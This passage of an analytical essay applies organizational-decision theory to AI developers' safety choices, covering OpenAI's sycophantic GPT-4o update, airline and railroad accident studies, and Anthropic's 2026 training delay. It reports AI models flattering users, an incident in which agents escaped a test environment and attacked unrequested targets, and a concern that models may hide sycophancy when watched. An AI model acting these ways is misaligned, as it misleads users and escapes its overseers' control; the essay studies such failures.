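The two accounts differ on what the expert testers said. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the word appeared in the channel but not in the formal test results. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

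OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back HH, an update with good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released HH because the trial users liked it. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) notes that doubts about a model's personality could not block a launch the way a failed test for catastrophic risk could. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

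Users complained immediately. One jokingly proposed a soggy cereal cafe, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test was also vulnerable to sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A flattering model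 would therefore probably do well on the measures OpenAI used to choose among versions.

### The missing test

Others had been testing for sycophancy for years. Anthropic developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) then found the behavior in five AI assistants and showed that human feedback can encourage it. They released their tests for anyone to use, according to *For chatting with ai*, an online guide by Artificial Ideas. In one test, when the user challenged an early Claude model's correct answers, the model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

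OpenAI had its own reasons to test. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but nobody had made that work part of the release process.

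It is less clear that an existing test would have stopped HH. A model that holds to correct answers under pressure might still call a bad business plan brilliant. Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should definitely have had tests for sycophancy, but he also asked what they would have shown. He ran his own tests after the rollback and called the results "extremely weird" in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He had warned Goldman that training against sycophancy might teach a model to avoid it only when it would be obvious.

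OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to formally approve a model's behavior before each launch. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates. Hands-on testing was already routine, so the important change was that OpenAI would let the results block a release. In May 2025 it had only announced this change. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of alignment tests, but nothing public connects that decision to its sycophancy promises.

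### Limited attention or a preference for engagement

OpenAI's failure to look for the problem fits the theory of limited attention well. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. According to the post-mortem, deeply personal advice was not a primary focus because the company had seen less of this use of ChatGPT a year earlier.

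The harm would also not have shown up in the usage figures. After August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, that share would be seven people, too few to affect an average. If those seven came back every day, the test would count their return as satisfaction. In a study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent return is therefore a poor sign of a user's well-being, though the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm.

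Other facts suggest that OpenAI knew what it was choosing. The testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, who preferred the usage figures. After the rollback, OpenAI returned to its March version, although Altman publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. By then OpenAI was well aware of the sycophancy and accepted some of it to keep those gains.

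Former employees also dispute how surprising the harm was. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology in about 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of the harm to users, she said, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account shows that people in the company knew of the danger, but not that those who approved HH had it in mind. A warning that policy researchers debated five years earlier might never have come up in a launch meeting in 2025.

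A cost-benefit explanation could still account for the missing test, even though running it would have taken little effort. If the test had the power to block a launch, OpenAI might have had to give up the version that users liked best, so managers who cared mostly about engagement would have had a reason not to want the result. There is no public evidence that anyone proposed the test and was refused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such evaluations was already under way and needed to go faster, which sounds more like low priority than deliberate avoidance.

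The two explanations also overlap. Executives chose to measure daily use because they wanted a successful product, and two years later that measure shaped what people saw when they compared versions of GPT-4o. A preference for engagement can therefore influence a decision even if no one in the meeting chooses engagement over safety.

Internal records could show how much a preference for engagement and limited attention each contributed. If managers approved HH even though the launch document described it as flattering users and encouraging dependence, that would be strong evidence of preference. If the document's only warning was that some testers found the tone slightly off, limited attention would be the better explanation. Other problems the company missed or left unfixed would also help distinguish the two. A company with limited attention should miss problems that drive users away, such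 as needless refusals, about as often as problems that keep them coming back, while a company that prefers engagement should leave mostly the second kind unfixed.

The best test would be a later decision in which managers had a sycophancy score that conflicted with a usage figure. OpenAI came close to this in October 2025. GPT-5, which it had released in August, was less validating and safer for people in distress, but some users found it cold. Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

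From April to October, OpenAI's emphasis moved from usage to safety and back to usage, much as Cyert and March would have predicted. But a company that weighed both goals continuously might have made the same changes once its safeguards improved and competition increased. Ignorance of the danger might partly explain the release of HH, but it cannot explain the October decisions, because OpenAI had measured the problem by then. Whether OpenAI struck a reasonable balance depends on how well the new safeguards worked. Outside researchers found that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems but still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

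## Searching for fixes after a failure

OpenAI did not promise to test for sycophancy before each release until users had complained about a sycophantic model. Cyert and March called this pattern problemistic search. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, they argued that a company looks for a new way of doing things mainly when its results fall short of what it expected, and that it stops looking once results recover. Problemistic search helps explain why a team started looking for a safeguard when it did, while satisficing explains why it stops at the first one that is good enough.

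### From shortfall to recovery

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that works on customers' files. It has come to expect about 4 incidents a quarter in which the agent deletes something it should have kept. That number is the company's aspiration level, the line its managers draw between success and failure. One quarter there are 8 incidents, 4 more than the aspiration level, and the managers ask for a fix.

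Staff first look for fixes close to where the failure appeared and close to what the company already does. The deletions happened in the file tool, so the engineers who maintain that tool get the job. They make the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, as another of the company's tools already does, and incidents fall to 6. That is still too many, so staff search more widely. They talk to other teams, read about competitors, and learn that one rival keeps a hidden copy of everything its agent deletes. The company does the same, incidents fall to 3, and the managers turn to other work.

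The search ended before anyone examined the training process, which in this example rewards the agent for finishing quickly and is causing problems in other tools too. Managers who weighed all the benefits and drawbacks would have compared a change in training with the hidden copies, and might have chosen both. If the copies were worthwhile at 4 incidents a quarter, these managers would also have introduced them a year earlier.

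Cyert and March added that the search is biased. People's own training and hopes shape the causes they look for, so a security engineer tends to find a permissions problem where a researcher finds a problem with how the model was trained. When fixes near the symptom fail, the search often moves to the parts of the organization least able to resist it, such as a department with spare money or little power. The team that ends up changing its work may therefore be the one with the least influence, whatever caused the incident.

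Psychology may explain why the line between success and failure matters so much. *Unfinished business* (Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, 2023) connects aspiration levels with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. In this theory, people judge results against a reference point, and a loss weighs about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. For managers who expect 4 incidents, a rise to 6 would hurt about twice as much as a fall to 2 would please them, though each is a change of two incidents. But prospect theory describes individuals, and a company's response also depends on its managers' pay and past experience.

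### Expectations that follow results

A company's aspiration level changes with its experience. Researchers usually describe this with a weighted average:

*A*(*t*) = *aA*(*t* − 1) + (1 − *a*)*P*(*t* − 1)

Here *P*(*t*) is the company's performance in quarter *t*, *A*(*t*) is the performance it expects in that quarter, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight it gives its old expectation. If *a* is 0.5, the new expectation is halfway between the last expectation and the last result.

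Suppose the company in the example never finds a fix and has 8 incidents every quarter from now on. In the second quarter it expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 incidents, and the same calculation gives its expectation for each later quarter.

| Quarter | Incidents | Incidents the company expects | Gap it perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

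The perceived gap in quarter *n* is 4 × *a*^(*n* − 1), where a higher *a* means the company adjusts more slowly. If *a* is 0.5, the gap halves every quarter although nothing has improved. If *a* is 0.9, the company stays dissatisfied for longer, and the gap doesn't fall below 1 until the fifteenth quarter.

This matters because good fixes take time. Suppose managers pay for a search only while they perceive a gap of at least 2 incidents, and the best fix takes three quarters to build. If *a* is 0.5, they will stop paying after two quarters and never get the fix. If *a* is 0.9, they will pay for seven quarters, long enough to finish it. If incidents in the company where *a* is 0.5 fall to 6 in the fifth quarter, its managers will think they are doing well because by then they expect 7.75, even though 6 is 50% more than they once considered normal.

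This formula is only a convenient way to describe how people get used to things. Researchers choose the value of *a* that best fits a company's behavior, and managers don't calculate the formula themselves.

Companies also compare themselves with their peers. The social aspiration level is the average performance of the other companies, or

*S*(*t*) = [*P*₁(*t*) + *P*₂(*t*) + … + *P*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

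where the sum covers *n* competitors. If three competitors had 7, 9 and 11 incidents, their average is 9, and a company with 8 is doing slightly better than the industry. Its own history tells its managers they have a problem, and the comparison with competitors tells them they don't. If every company in an industry gets worse at the same rate, the social standard will never show any of them a failure.

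Managers with two standards can pick the more comfortable one. Blettner and colleagues describe research in which decision-makers interpret poor results in ways that protect their self-image, and so feel less need to act. Experience may make this worse. In one study they review, managers with longer careers were less able to recognize and respond to poor performance, apparently because they had become overconfident. For example, an executive who has overseen ten successful launches may treat a bad eleventh launch as a fluke.

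### Airlines that replace their aircraft

*Safe or Profitable?* (Gaba and Greve, 2019) is one of the few tests of this theory that deal with safety. Gaba and Greve matched accident records with data on airline fleets worldwide to study how airlines respond after losing an aircraft in an accident. Replacing aircraft is an expensive response, because an airline often has to sell at a discount and buy at a premium.

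Airlines sold more aircraft after an accident, as the theory predicts. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, the increase was nearly twice as large when profits were low. Among those with worse records, airlines with low profits were 50 percent more likely to sell than highly profitable ones, according to INSEAD Knowledge. If safety depended mainly on spare money, the more profitable airlines should have responded more. Gaba and Greve attribute the pattern to managers responding most strongly to whichever goal they consider more important for survival.

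The choice of remedy also fits the idea that people search for fixes near the symptom. A crash may result from poor maintenance or training, but passengers and newspapers associate it with a type of aircraft. Gaba and Greve measured the tone of press coverage of each aircraft model after an accident and found that airlines with low profits were more inclined to sell a model when its coverage was most negative. Accident rates influenced these decisions more than press coverage did.

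A calculating manager could behave the same way. If a second accident would bankrupt one airline but only embarrass another, the first gains more from a safer fleet. An airline short of money may also want to sell aircraft for cash and use an accident to justify the sale, although selling cheaply and buying replacements at a premium is a poor way to raise money. The study is good evidence that failure sets off change and that an airline's finances affect how much it changes, but it can't show whether managers had neglected a fleet problem they could have found earlier.

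Greve also pointed out, in INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, that an airline can improve safety in some ways while reducing it in others. Senior managers decide on aircraft, and they know what another accident would do to the company. People further down know less about how their decisions affect safety and aren't responsible for the airline's survival, so when profits fall they may cut costs in ways that make flying slightly more dangerous. Greve suggests that senior managers may even replace aircraft partly to make up for cuts they suspect but can't see.

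In 2019, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, Gaba and Greve used their results to predict that widespread cancellations were unlikely, because many of the aircraft's biggest customers were profitable budget airlines. The pandemic sharply reduced air travel a year later, so the cancellations that followed are a poor test of that prediction.

### Railroads that learn from other railroads

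A company that has run out of fixes near the symptom is supposed to look further away. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, tested this with the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They checked whether the benefit a railroad got from its own experience of running trains and having accidents, and from other railroads' experience, depended on how close its accident rate was to its aspiration level.

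Baum and Dahlin found that the further railroads were from their aspiration levels, the less they learned from their own experience and the more they learned from other railroads'. They conclude that a company refines what it already does when it is near its target and explores alternatives when it is far away.

Problemistic search does not easily explain part of this result. A railroad with far more accidents than it expected has a reason to look elsewhere for ideas, but a railroad with far fewer has no problem to solve, and it also benefited more from other railroads' experience. Cyert and March's idea of slack may explain this, since a company that is doing well has spare resources to let people look around. The pattern also resembles Madsen's finding that airlines had the most accidents when their profits were close to target, though Madsen measured distance from a profit target and Baum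 and Dahlin measured distance from an expected accident rate. Another limitation is that Baum and Dahlin inferred learning from the cost of accidents and did not observe any searching directly.

In a later chapter, Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours?*, distinguish four ways in which an organization can learn from failures:

- It analyzes its own accidents.
- It copies what other organizations did after theirs.
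- It adopts the recommendations of an outside agency that investigated a particular accident.
- It obeys rules that regulators wrote after studying accidents across the whole industry.

Only the first of these requires the organization to have had an accident itself. Government investigators have analyzed American railroad accidents for decades. AI developers have had much less outside analysis, so when one has an incident, the others may learn little beyond what it chooses to publish.

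### How large the effect is

Most research on aspiration levels is about financial performance. Researchers compare a company's profits with its past profits or its competitors', then check whether it spent more on research, took more risks or changed its strategy. Many studies find that companies do more of these things when performance falls below the aspiration level, but some find that they do less. When performance is above it, some studies find that companies do less and others that they do more.

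Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, combined 263 estimates from 156 studies. The average effects for different kinds of company and response ranged from −0.106 to 0.055. If these are correlations, as is common in such reviews, the largest accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in how much companies responded. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), a review of 113 studies, and Blettner and colleagues' review of 205 studies both try to explain why the effects vary so much.

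One reason may be that falling short of a target can have opposite effects. A company slightly below its target looks for improvements, but one so far below that it fears collapse may stop thinking about the target and concentrate on survival, which often means taking fewer risks. If a study includes both kinds of company, their responses will partly cancel out. Measurement error also shrinks the averages, because researchers can only guess what targets managers had.

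Given these numbers, a company's profits are a poor basis for predicting what it will do next quarter. The numbers are less informative about accidents, because the loss of an aircraft is much harder to overlook or explain away than a fall in profit margin from 6 percent to 5. The 55 percent rise in aircraft sales at the less profitable airlines Gaba and Greve studied is also a large change. A reasonable guess is that ordinary shortfalls have small effects and dramatic ones have large effects, but few studies have compared the two directly.

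### Companies without an accident rate

Airlines and railroads have accidents often enough to calculate a rate. AI developers worry most about harms that have rarely or never happened, so they have no similar rate for tracking those harms from quarter to quarter.

Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each quarter of a serious break-out by one of its models. Its chance of getting through three years without one is 0.98^12, or 78 percent. If the quarterly risk doubles to 4 percent, that chance is still 61 percent. In most cases, managers at the more dangerous company would see the same record as managers at the safer one, with no break-outs in any quarter. By the formula, they would come to expect none and would therefore see no gap between what they expected and what happened.

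Then a break-out happens, and the number for that quarter is 1. If *a* is 0.5, the company expects half an incident the next quarter. When it has none, it appears to be beating its target, even if the underlying danger never changed.

Developers also have scores from tests for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and counts of the alarms their monitors raise. But a new model can often do things the old tests didn't cover, which makes this year's score hard to compare with last year's, and the historical formula requires that comparison. Counts of minor incidents would be more useful, although they depend on how hard a company looks for them, so a developer that installs better monitors will seem to get worse.

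Managers therefore learn from a public incident that they have a problem, much as an airline's managers learn from its accident rate. Everyone else learns of it at the same time, which makes the problem hard to redefine. The incident also gives managers a symptom near which to search for a fix. The Hugging Face incident was an escape from a test environment, and afterward OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments.

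But people have to agree that an incident was a failure, and how bad it was. This is easy when an airline destroys an aircraft, but can be harder with an AI incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He thought it was serious because a swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Managers who read the same reports will therefore see a very large shortfall if they accept his argument, and almost none if they count only the actual damage.

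### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei (2026) published on November 30, seems to contradict the whole account. It proposed legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. The company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve models' capabilities to alignment and other projects.

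*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a paragraph in which Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's decision to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He also wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. If so, Anthropic stopped to look for improvements without a failure having prompted it.

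A defender of problemistic search could reply that Anthropic created its own shortfall by raising its aspiration level. Suppose the company rated its security at 6 out of 10 and was content with that. If it then decides that the next model needs an 8, it has a gap of 2, though its security is no worse. This fits Amodei's wording well. But the historical formula can't produce such a jump, because it bases expectations only on past results. The social formula could produce one if Anthropic's competitors had become safer, and OpenAI had tightened its rules by then. Without an independent reason for the higher standard, the reply is too easy, because it could explain any improvement by assuming that the company had started to expect more of itself.

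Amodei wrote in his September essay that the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in speeding up AI development had convinced him that the industry had to slow down. He said every leading developer should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them", and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. His denial in November is compatible with this, because it most naturally means that nothing had gone wrong at Anthropic that autumn to force the delay. An accident at a competitor could still have changed his mind months before. Anthropic could also learn from METR's outside investigation of the incident, and Amodei drew on METR's report.

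The remedies only partly match the incident, though. Better alignment is an obvious response to OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody asked them to attack. But Anthropic also aimed to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody stole any weights in the Hugging Face incident. Stronger protection would make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company, but it mainly defends against human thieves. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Chinese developers were finding it harder to learn from American models by training on their answers, which would make stealing the weights more attractive. That is a guess, but it would explain the interest in security better than the Hugging Face incident does.

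### Pressure from employees

Employees had been worried for months before Anthropic's unilateral six-week delay. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 staff at leading AI companies, warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement is good evidence that concern was widespread before the delay, but weaker evidence that the signatories caused the delay, because they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI and described each company as being under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

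Staff can also influence a company by choosing where to work. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, but if it is even roughly true, Anthropic has a commercial reason to act before an accident, because waiting for one would make it less attractive to recruits.

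### A delay that may have cost little

Managers weighing costs against benefits could act without a failure if they had evidence that the danger had grown or that caution had become easier to afford. In November Anthropic had both. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and Karpf (2026) had noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it had had two consecutive profitable quarters and was winning the race with OpenAI. Cyert and March would call these spare resources slack. Gaba and Greve's airlines responded most strongly when profits were low, but Anthropic took its precautions while it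 was doing unusually well.

People disagree about how much the six-week delay mattered. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so small because research and development continue in the meantime. The two assessments measure different things, since a company can fall weeks behind its rivals on one model while the industry as a whole slows by only days. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company keeps this up, it would be a new safety practice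 rather than a single decision like the six-week delay, and Lifland expects it would matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had sacrificed anything, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. No public information rules this out. A second commenter replied that someone inside would expose such a trick, and Anthropic has also let outside evaluators into the company, so it would be taking a considerable risk for a small gain in reputation.

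The accident at OpenAI probably contributed to the delay, since Amodei had given it as a reason for slowing down less than three months before. But he gave equal weight to the acceleration of AI, which was a forecast of danger rather than a failure. The case therefore counts against the strict version of problemistic search, in which a company looks for fixes after its own results fall short. It is compatible with a looser version that includes other companies' failures, but that version is hard to test. With several large developers, one will usually have had an incident in the past six months, so almost any new safety measure will follow one.

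Anthropic's next actions could help distinguish between the explanations. If the Hugging Face incident was the main cause, managers should lose interest as time passes, and the 100 employees should gradually return to making models more capable. If the main cause was the speed of AI development, the employees should stay where they are as long as development remains that fast.

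## Solutions that exist before the problem

Many fixes are older than the failures that lead companies to use them, whereas in problemistic search a failure comes first and staff then look for a fix. Sandboxes and tests for sycophancy, for example, existed years before OpenAI's incidents made them urgent. When fixes already exist, a company's choice may depend on which are ready, and who is present, when its managers have to make a decision.

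### Four streams

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, developed this idea from studies of universities. March had written *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* with Cyert nine years earlier. The new model describes an organization as four streams that flow largely independently of each other:

- Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside the organization, from their pay to a crisis in the news.
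- Solutions are things somebody has already produced, such as a computer system or a testing method.
- Participants come and go, depending on what else they have to do.
- Choice opportunities are occasions when the organization has to decide something, such as whether to sign a contract or hire someone.

"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" compares a choice opportunity, such as a meeting, to a garbage can because people throw into it whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A meeting about a chatbot's launch date may turn into an argument about overwork, or give an engineer a chance to show off a new monitoring tool. The decision will depend partly on who attends. The paper describes a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question". In practice, the people who built or sell the computer look for problems it could solve, and employees who promote a safety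 technique inside their company do the same for the technique.

Cohen and his coauthors meant the model for what they called an organized anarchy, which has three features. Its goals are unclear or inconsistent, and its members often discover what they want by acting. They understand their own methods poorly, so they rely on trial and error. The people who make a particular kind of decision also keep changing. Cohen and his coauthors thought that every organization is like this in part, some of the time.

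### The simulation

Cohen and colleagues turned the theory into a computer program with ten decision-makers, ten choices, 20 problems and 20 time periods. One choice and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods. Together the decision-makers supply 5.5 units of energy, or effort, per period. The program multiplies this by 0.6 to represent the quality of the available solutions, which leaves 3.3 units per period and 66 for the whole run. Each problem needs 1.1 units under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy load. Solving all 20 problems under a heavy load takes 66 units, so in principle the organization has enough energy under any load.

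In each period, every decision-maker works on one choice, the one that looks closest to a decision. Every problem also attaches itself to one choice by the same rule. (A real problem moves when the people who care about it raise it at a different meeting.) The organization makes a choice as soon as the energy spent on it covers the needs of all the problems attached to it at that moment. This can happen in three ways:

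- In a decision by resolution, people work on the attached problems until they solve them.
- In a decision by oversight, people make a new choice quickly, while the problems are attached to other choices.
- In a decision by flight, the problems leave for another choice, and the organization can then make the original choice without solving them.

Cohen and colleagues also varied the access structure, which determines which problems can attach to which choices. With unsegmented access, any problem can attach to any choice. With hierarchical access, important problems can attach to many choices, and important choices are open only to important problems. With specialized access, each problem can attach to only one choice. They applied the same three patterns to decision-makers and tried three ways of dividing energy among them. Combined with the three loads, these variations made 81 kinds of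 organization. They ran each with four orders of arrival, for 324 runs.

On average, the organizations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. The table shows the share of choices that solved any problem.

| Load | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
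| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Specialized access does best because each problem can attach to only one choice. But problems wait longer for that choice to come up, and decisions usually take longer too. In organizations with a hierarchy, 86 percent of the important choices that arrived early were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54 percent of the unimportant ones. Important problems, however, did somewhat better than unimportant ones, mainly among problems that arrived late.

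### A small run by hand

Suppose an AI developer has one safety team, which can supply 3 units of effort a week, and two problems that need 5 units each. Its models keep escaping their test environment, and its monitors miss too many harmful actions. Three meetings come up: one in week 1 about releasing a coding agent, one in week 2 about the security budget, and one in week 4 about a cloud computing contract. The numbers are invented, and the rules are a simplified version of the program's.

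| Week | New meeting | Where the team works | Where the problems are | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release | Release | Release | Release has 3 of the 10 units it needs |
| 2 | Budget | Budget | Budget | Release approved by flight; budget has 3 of 10 |
| 3 | None | Budget | Budget | Budget has 6 of 10 |
| 4 | Contract | Contract | Budget | Contract approved by oversight |
| 5 | None | Budget | Budget | Budget has 9 of 10 |
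| 6 | None | Budget | Budget | Budget approved by resolution; both problems solved |

After week 1 the release is still 7 units short. The budget meeting has no problems yet, so a problem that moved there would need only its own 5 units. Both problems and the team move there for this reason. In week 4 the budget is only 4 units short, so the problems stay, but the team leaves to do a day's easy work on the contract.

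The company therefore releases the agent in week 2 with both problems unsolved. Without the budget meeting, the problems would have stayed attached to the release, and the company would have solved both before approving it in week 5. Nobody in the example prefers a riskier release, but the company makes one because of when the budget meeting opened.

### Critics and rebuilds

The rules also produce an odd result in the example, where the company approved the release in a week when nobody was working on it. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the original program and found that its agents move in lockstep, which they considered incompatible with a theory of independent streams. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator*, likewise found that decision-makers move together when access is unsegmented. The 1972 program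 also fails to detect the three styles of decision properly, and it sometimes makes a choice with no decision-maker. Its exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general idea that a company can make decisions without solving the problems involved.

Johan Olsen replied that he and his coauthors had deliberately made everyone move together, to convey how members of an organization keep meeting the same problems. But they had also presented this pattern as a finding. Fioretti and Lomi (2008) point out in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* that a simulation can't provide evidence for something its programmers built into it.

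They rebuilt the model to see whether the pattern would appear without this help. In their version, participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems move at random over a grid, and a decision can happen when the right combination lands on the same square. The new model reproduced five of the eight original findings. Most decisions were still made by oversight, and 63 percent of participants' encounters with problems were repeats, compared with 13 percent of their encounters with choice opportunities. The new model did not confirm that important problems get solved first.

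This answers the complaint about lockstep, but the main result arises simply because a participant, an opportunity and a solution are more likely to land on the same square than those three plus a problem. Real employees don't wander at random, so the rebuild shows that the theory is consistent, but not that it describes any company.

Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012), in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, tested the garbage can model on 64 volunteers. They put the volunteers into groups of four and gave each group a smaller version of the simulation, with eight choices and 16 problems. Each problem a group solved improved its members' chances of winning a cash prize, so the members had no conflicting goals.

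| Result | People | Original rule | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 16 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Choices made, out of 8 | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Choices made by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |

People followed the program's rule, going to the choice closest to a decision, in 57 percent of their moves. In another 34 percent, they went to the one furthest from a decision. They did not improve over ten rounds, and simulated players who moved at random solved twice as many problems. In further simulations, groups solved more problems when more members went to the hardest choice, apparently because the problems in this version needed so much work. The experiment is good evidence that sensible people tend to choose whatever looks nearly finished, even when this hurts the group. It is weaker evidence about flight, because the computer moved the problems.

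Nobuo Takahashi surveyed Japanese workplaces about *yarisugoshi*, roughly the practice of letting an instruction pass by until it no longer matters. Business people at first told him that it didn't exist. *On the “yarisugoshi” phenomenon* (Takahashi, 2023) reports that about half of all people experience it, and that it helps organizations cope with overload and incompetent supervisors. This resembles flight in the garbage can model, although he notes that the phenomenon is interesting apart from that model.

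Bendor and colleagues' more basic objection was that the verbal theory is too loose to build on. If a meeting solves a problem, a supporter can call that resolution, and if it doesn't, flight or oversight. In *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science Review* (2010), Healy accuses them of attacking the simulation because they couldn't effectively attack the central image. That difficulty may be why the idea survived the criticism, but it doesn't answer their objection, because no evidence could count against an image.

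A narrower version of the theory can be tested. It holds that a company's staff knew of a workable practice well before the company adopted it, and that the company adopted it when something such as an accident, a new committee or a new product created an occasion for a decision. If the company adopted the practice because it had become cheaper or a trial had shown that it worked, the cost-benefit explanation fits better. If staff invented the practice after a failure, problemistic search fits better.

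### AI developers as organized anarchies

AI developers most resemble an organized anarchy in how poorly they understand their methods. For example, OpenAI didn't expect its changes to GPT-4o to make the model so sycophantic. But developers understand some of their technology well. OpenAI used much smaller training runs to predict how well GPT-4 would predict text. Developers know roughly how much a model will improve with more computing power, but much less about how it will behave.

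The people involved in decisions also keep changing. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that 80 percent of employees stayed at Anthropic for at least two years, and 67 percent at OpenAI. Growth also changes who is involved. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had grown from about 1,000 people to over 3,000 in that time, which put him in the top 30 percent by length of service. He described three or four prototypes of the coding agent Codex circulating before the company decided to launch one, each built by a few people who hadn't asked permission. The prototypes fit the pattern of solutions that exist before there is an occasion to use them, though this is one engineer's account of one year.

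Release decisions are less fluid. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns them to particular posts, even if the people in those posts change. The company's 30-minute rule for critical alarms goes further and resembles specialized access in the simulation, because the problem can be handled in only one place.

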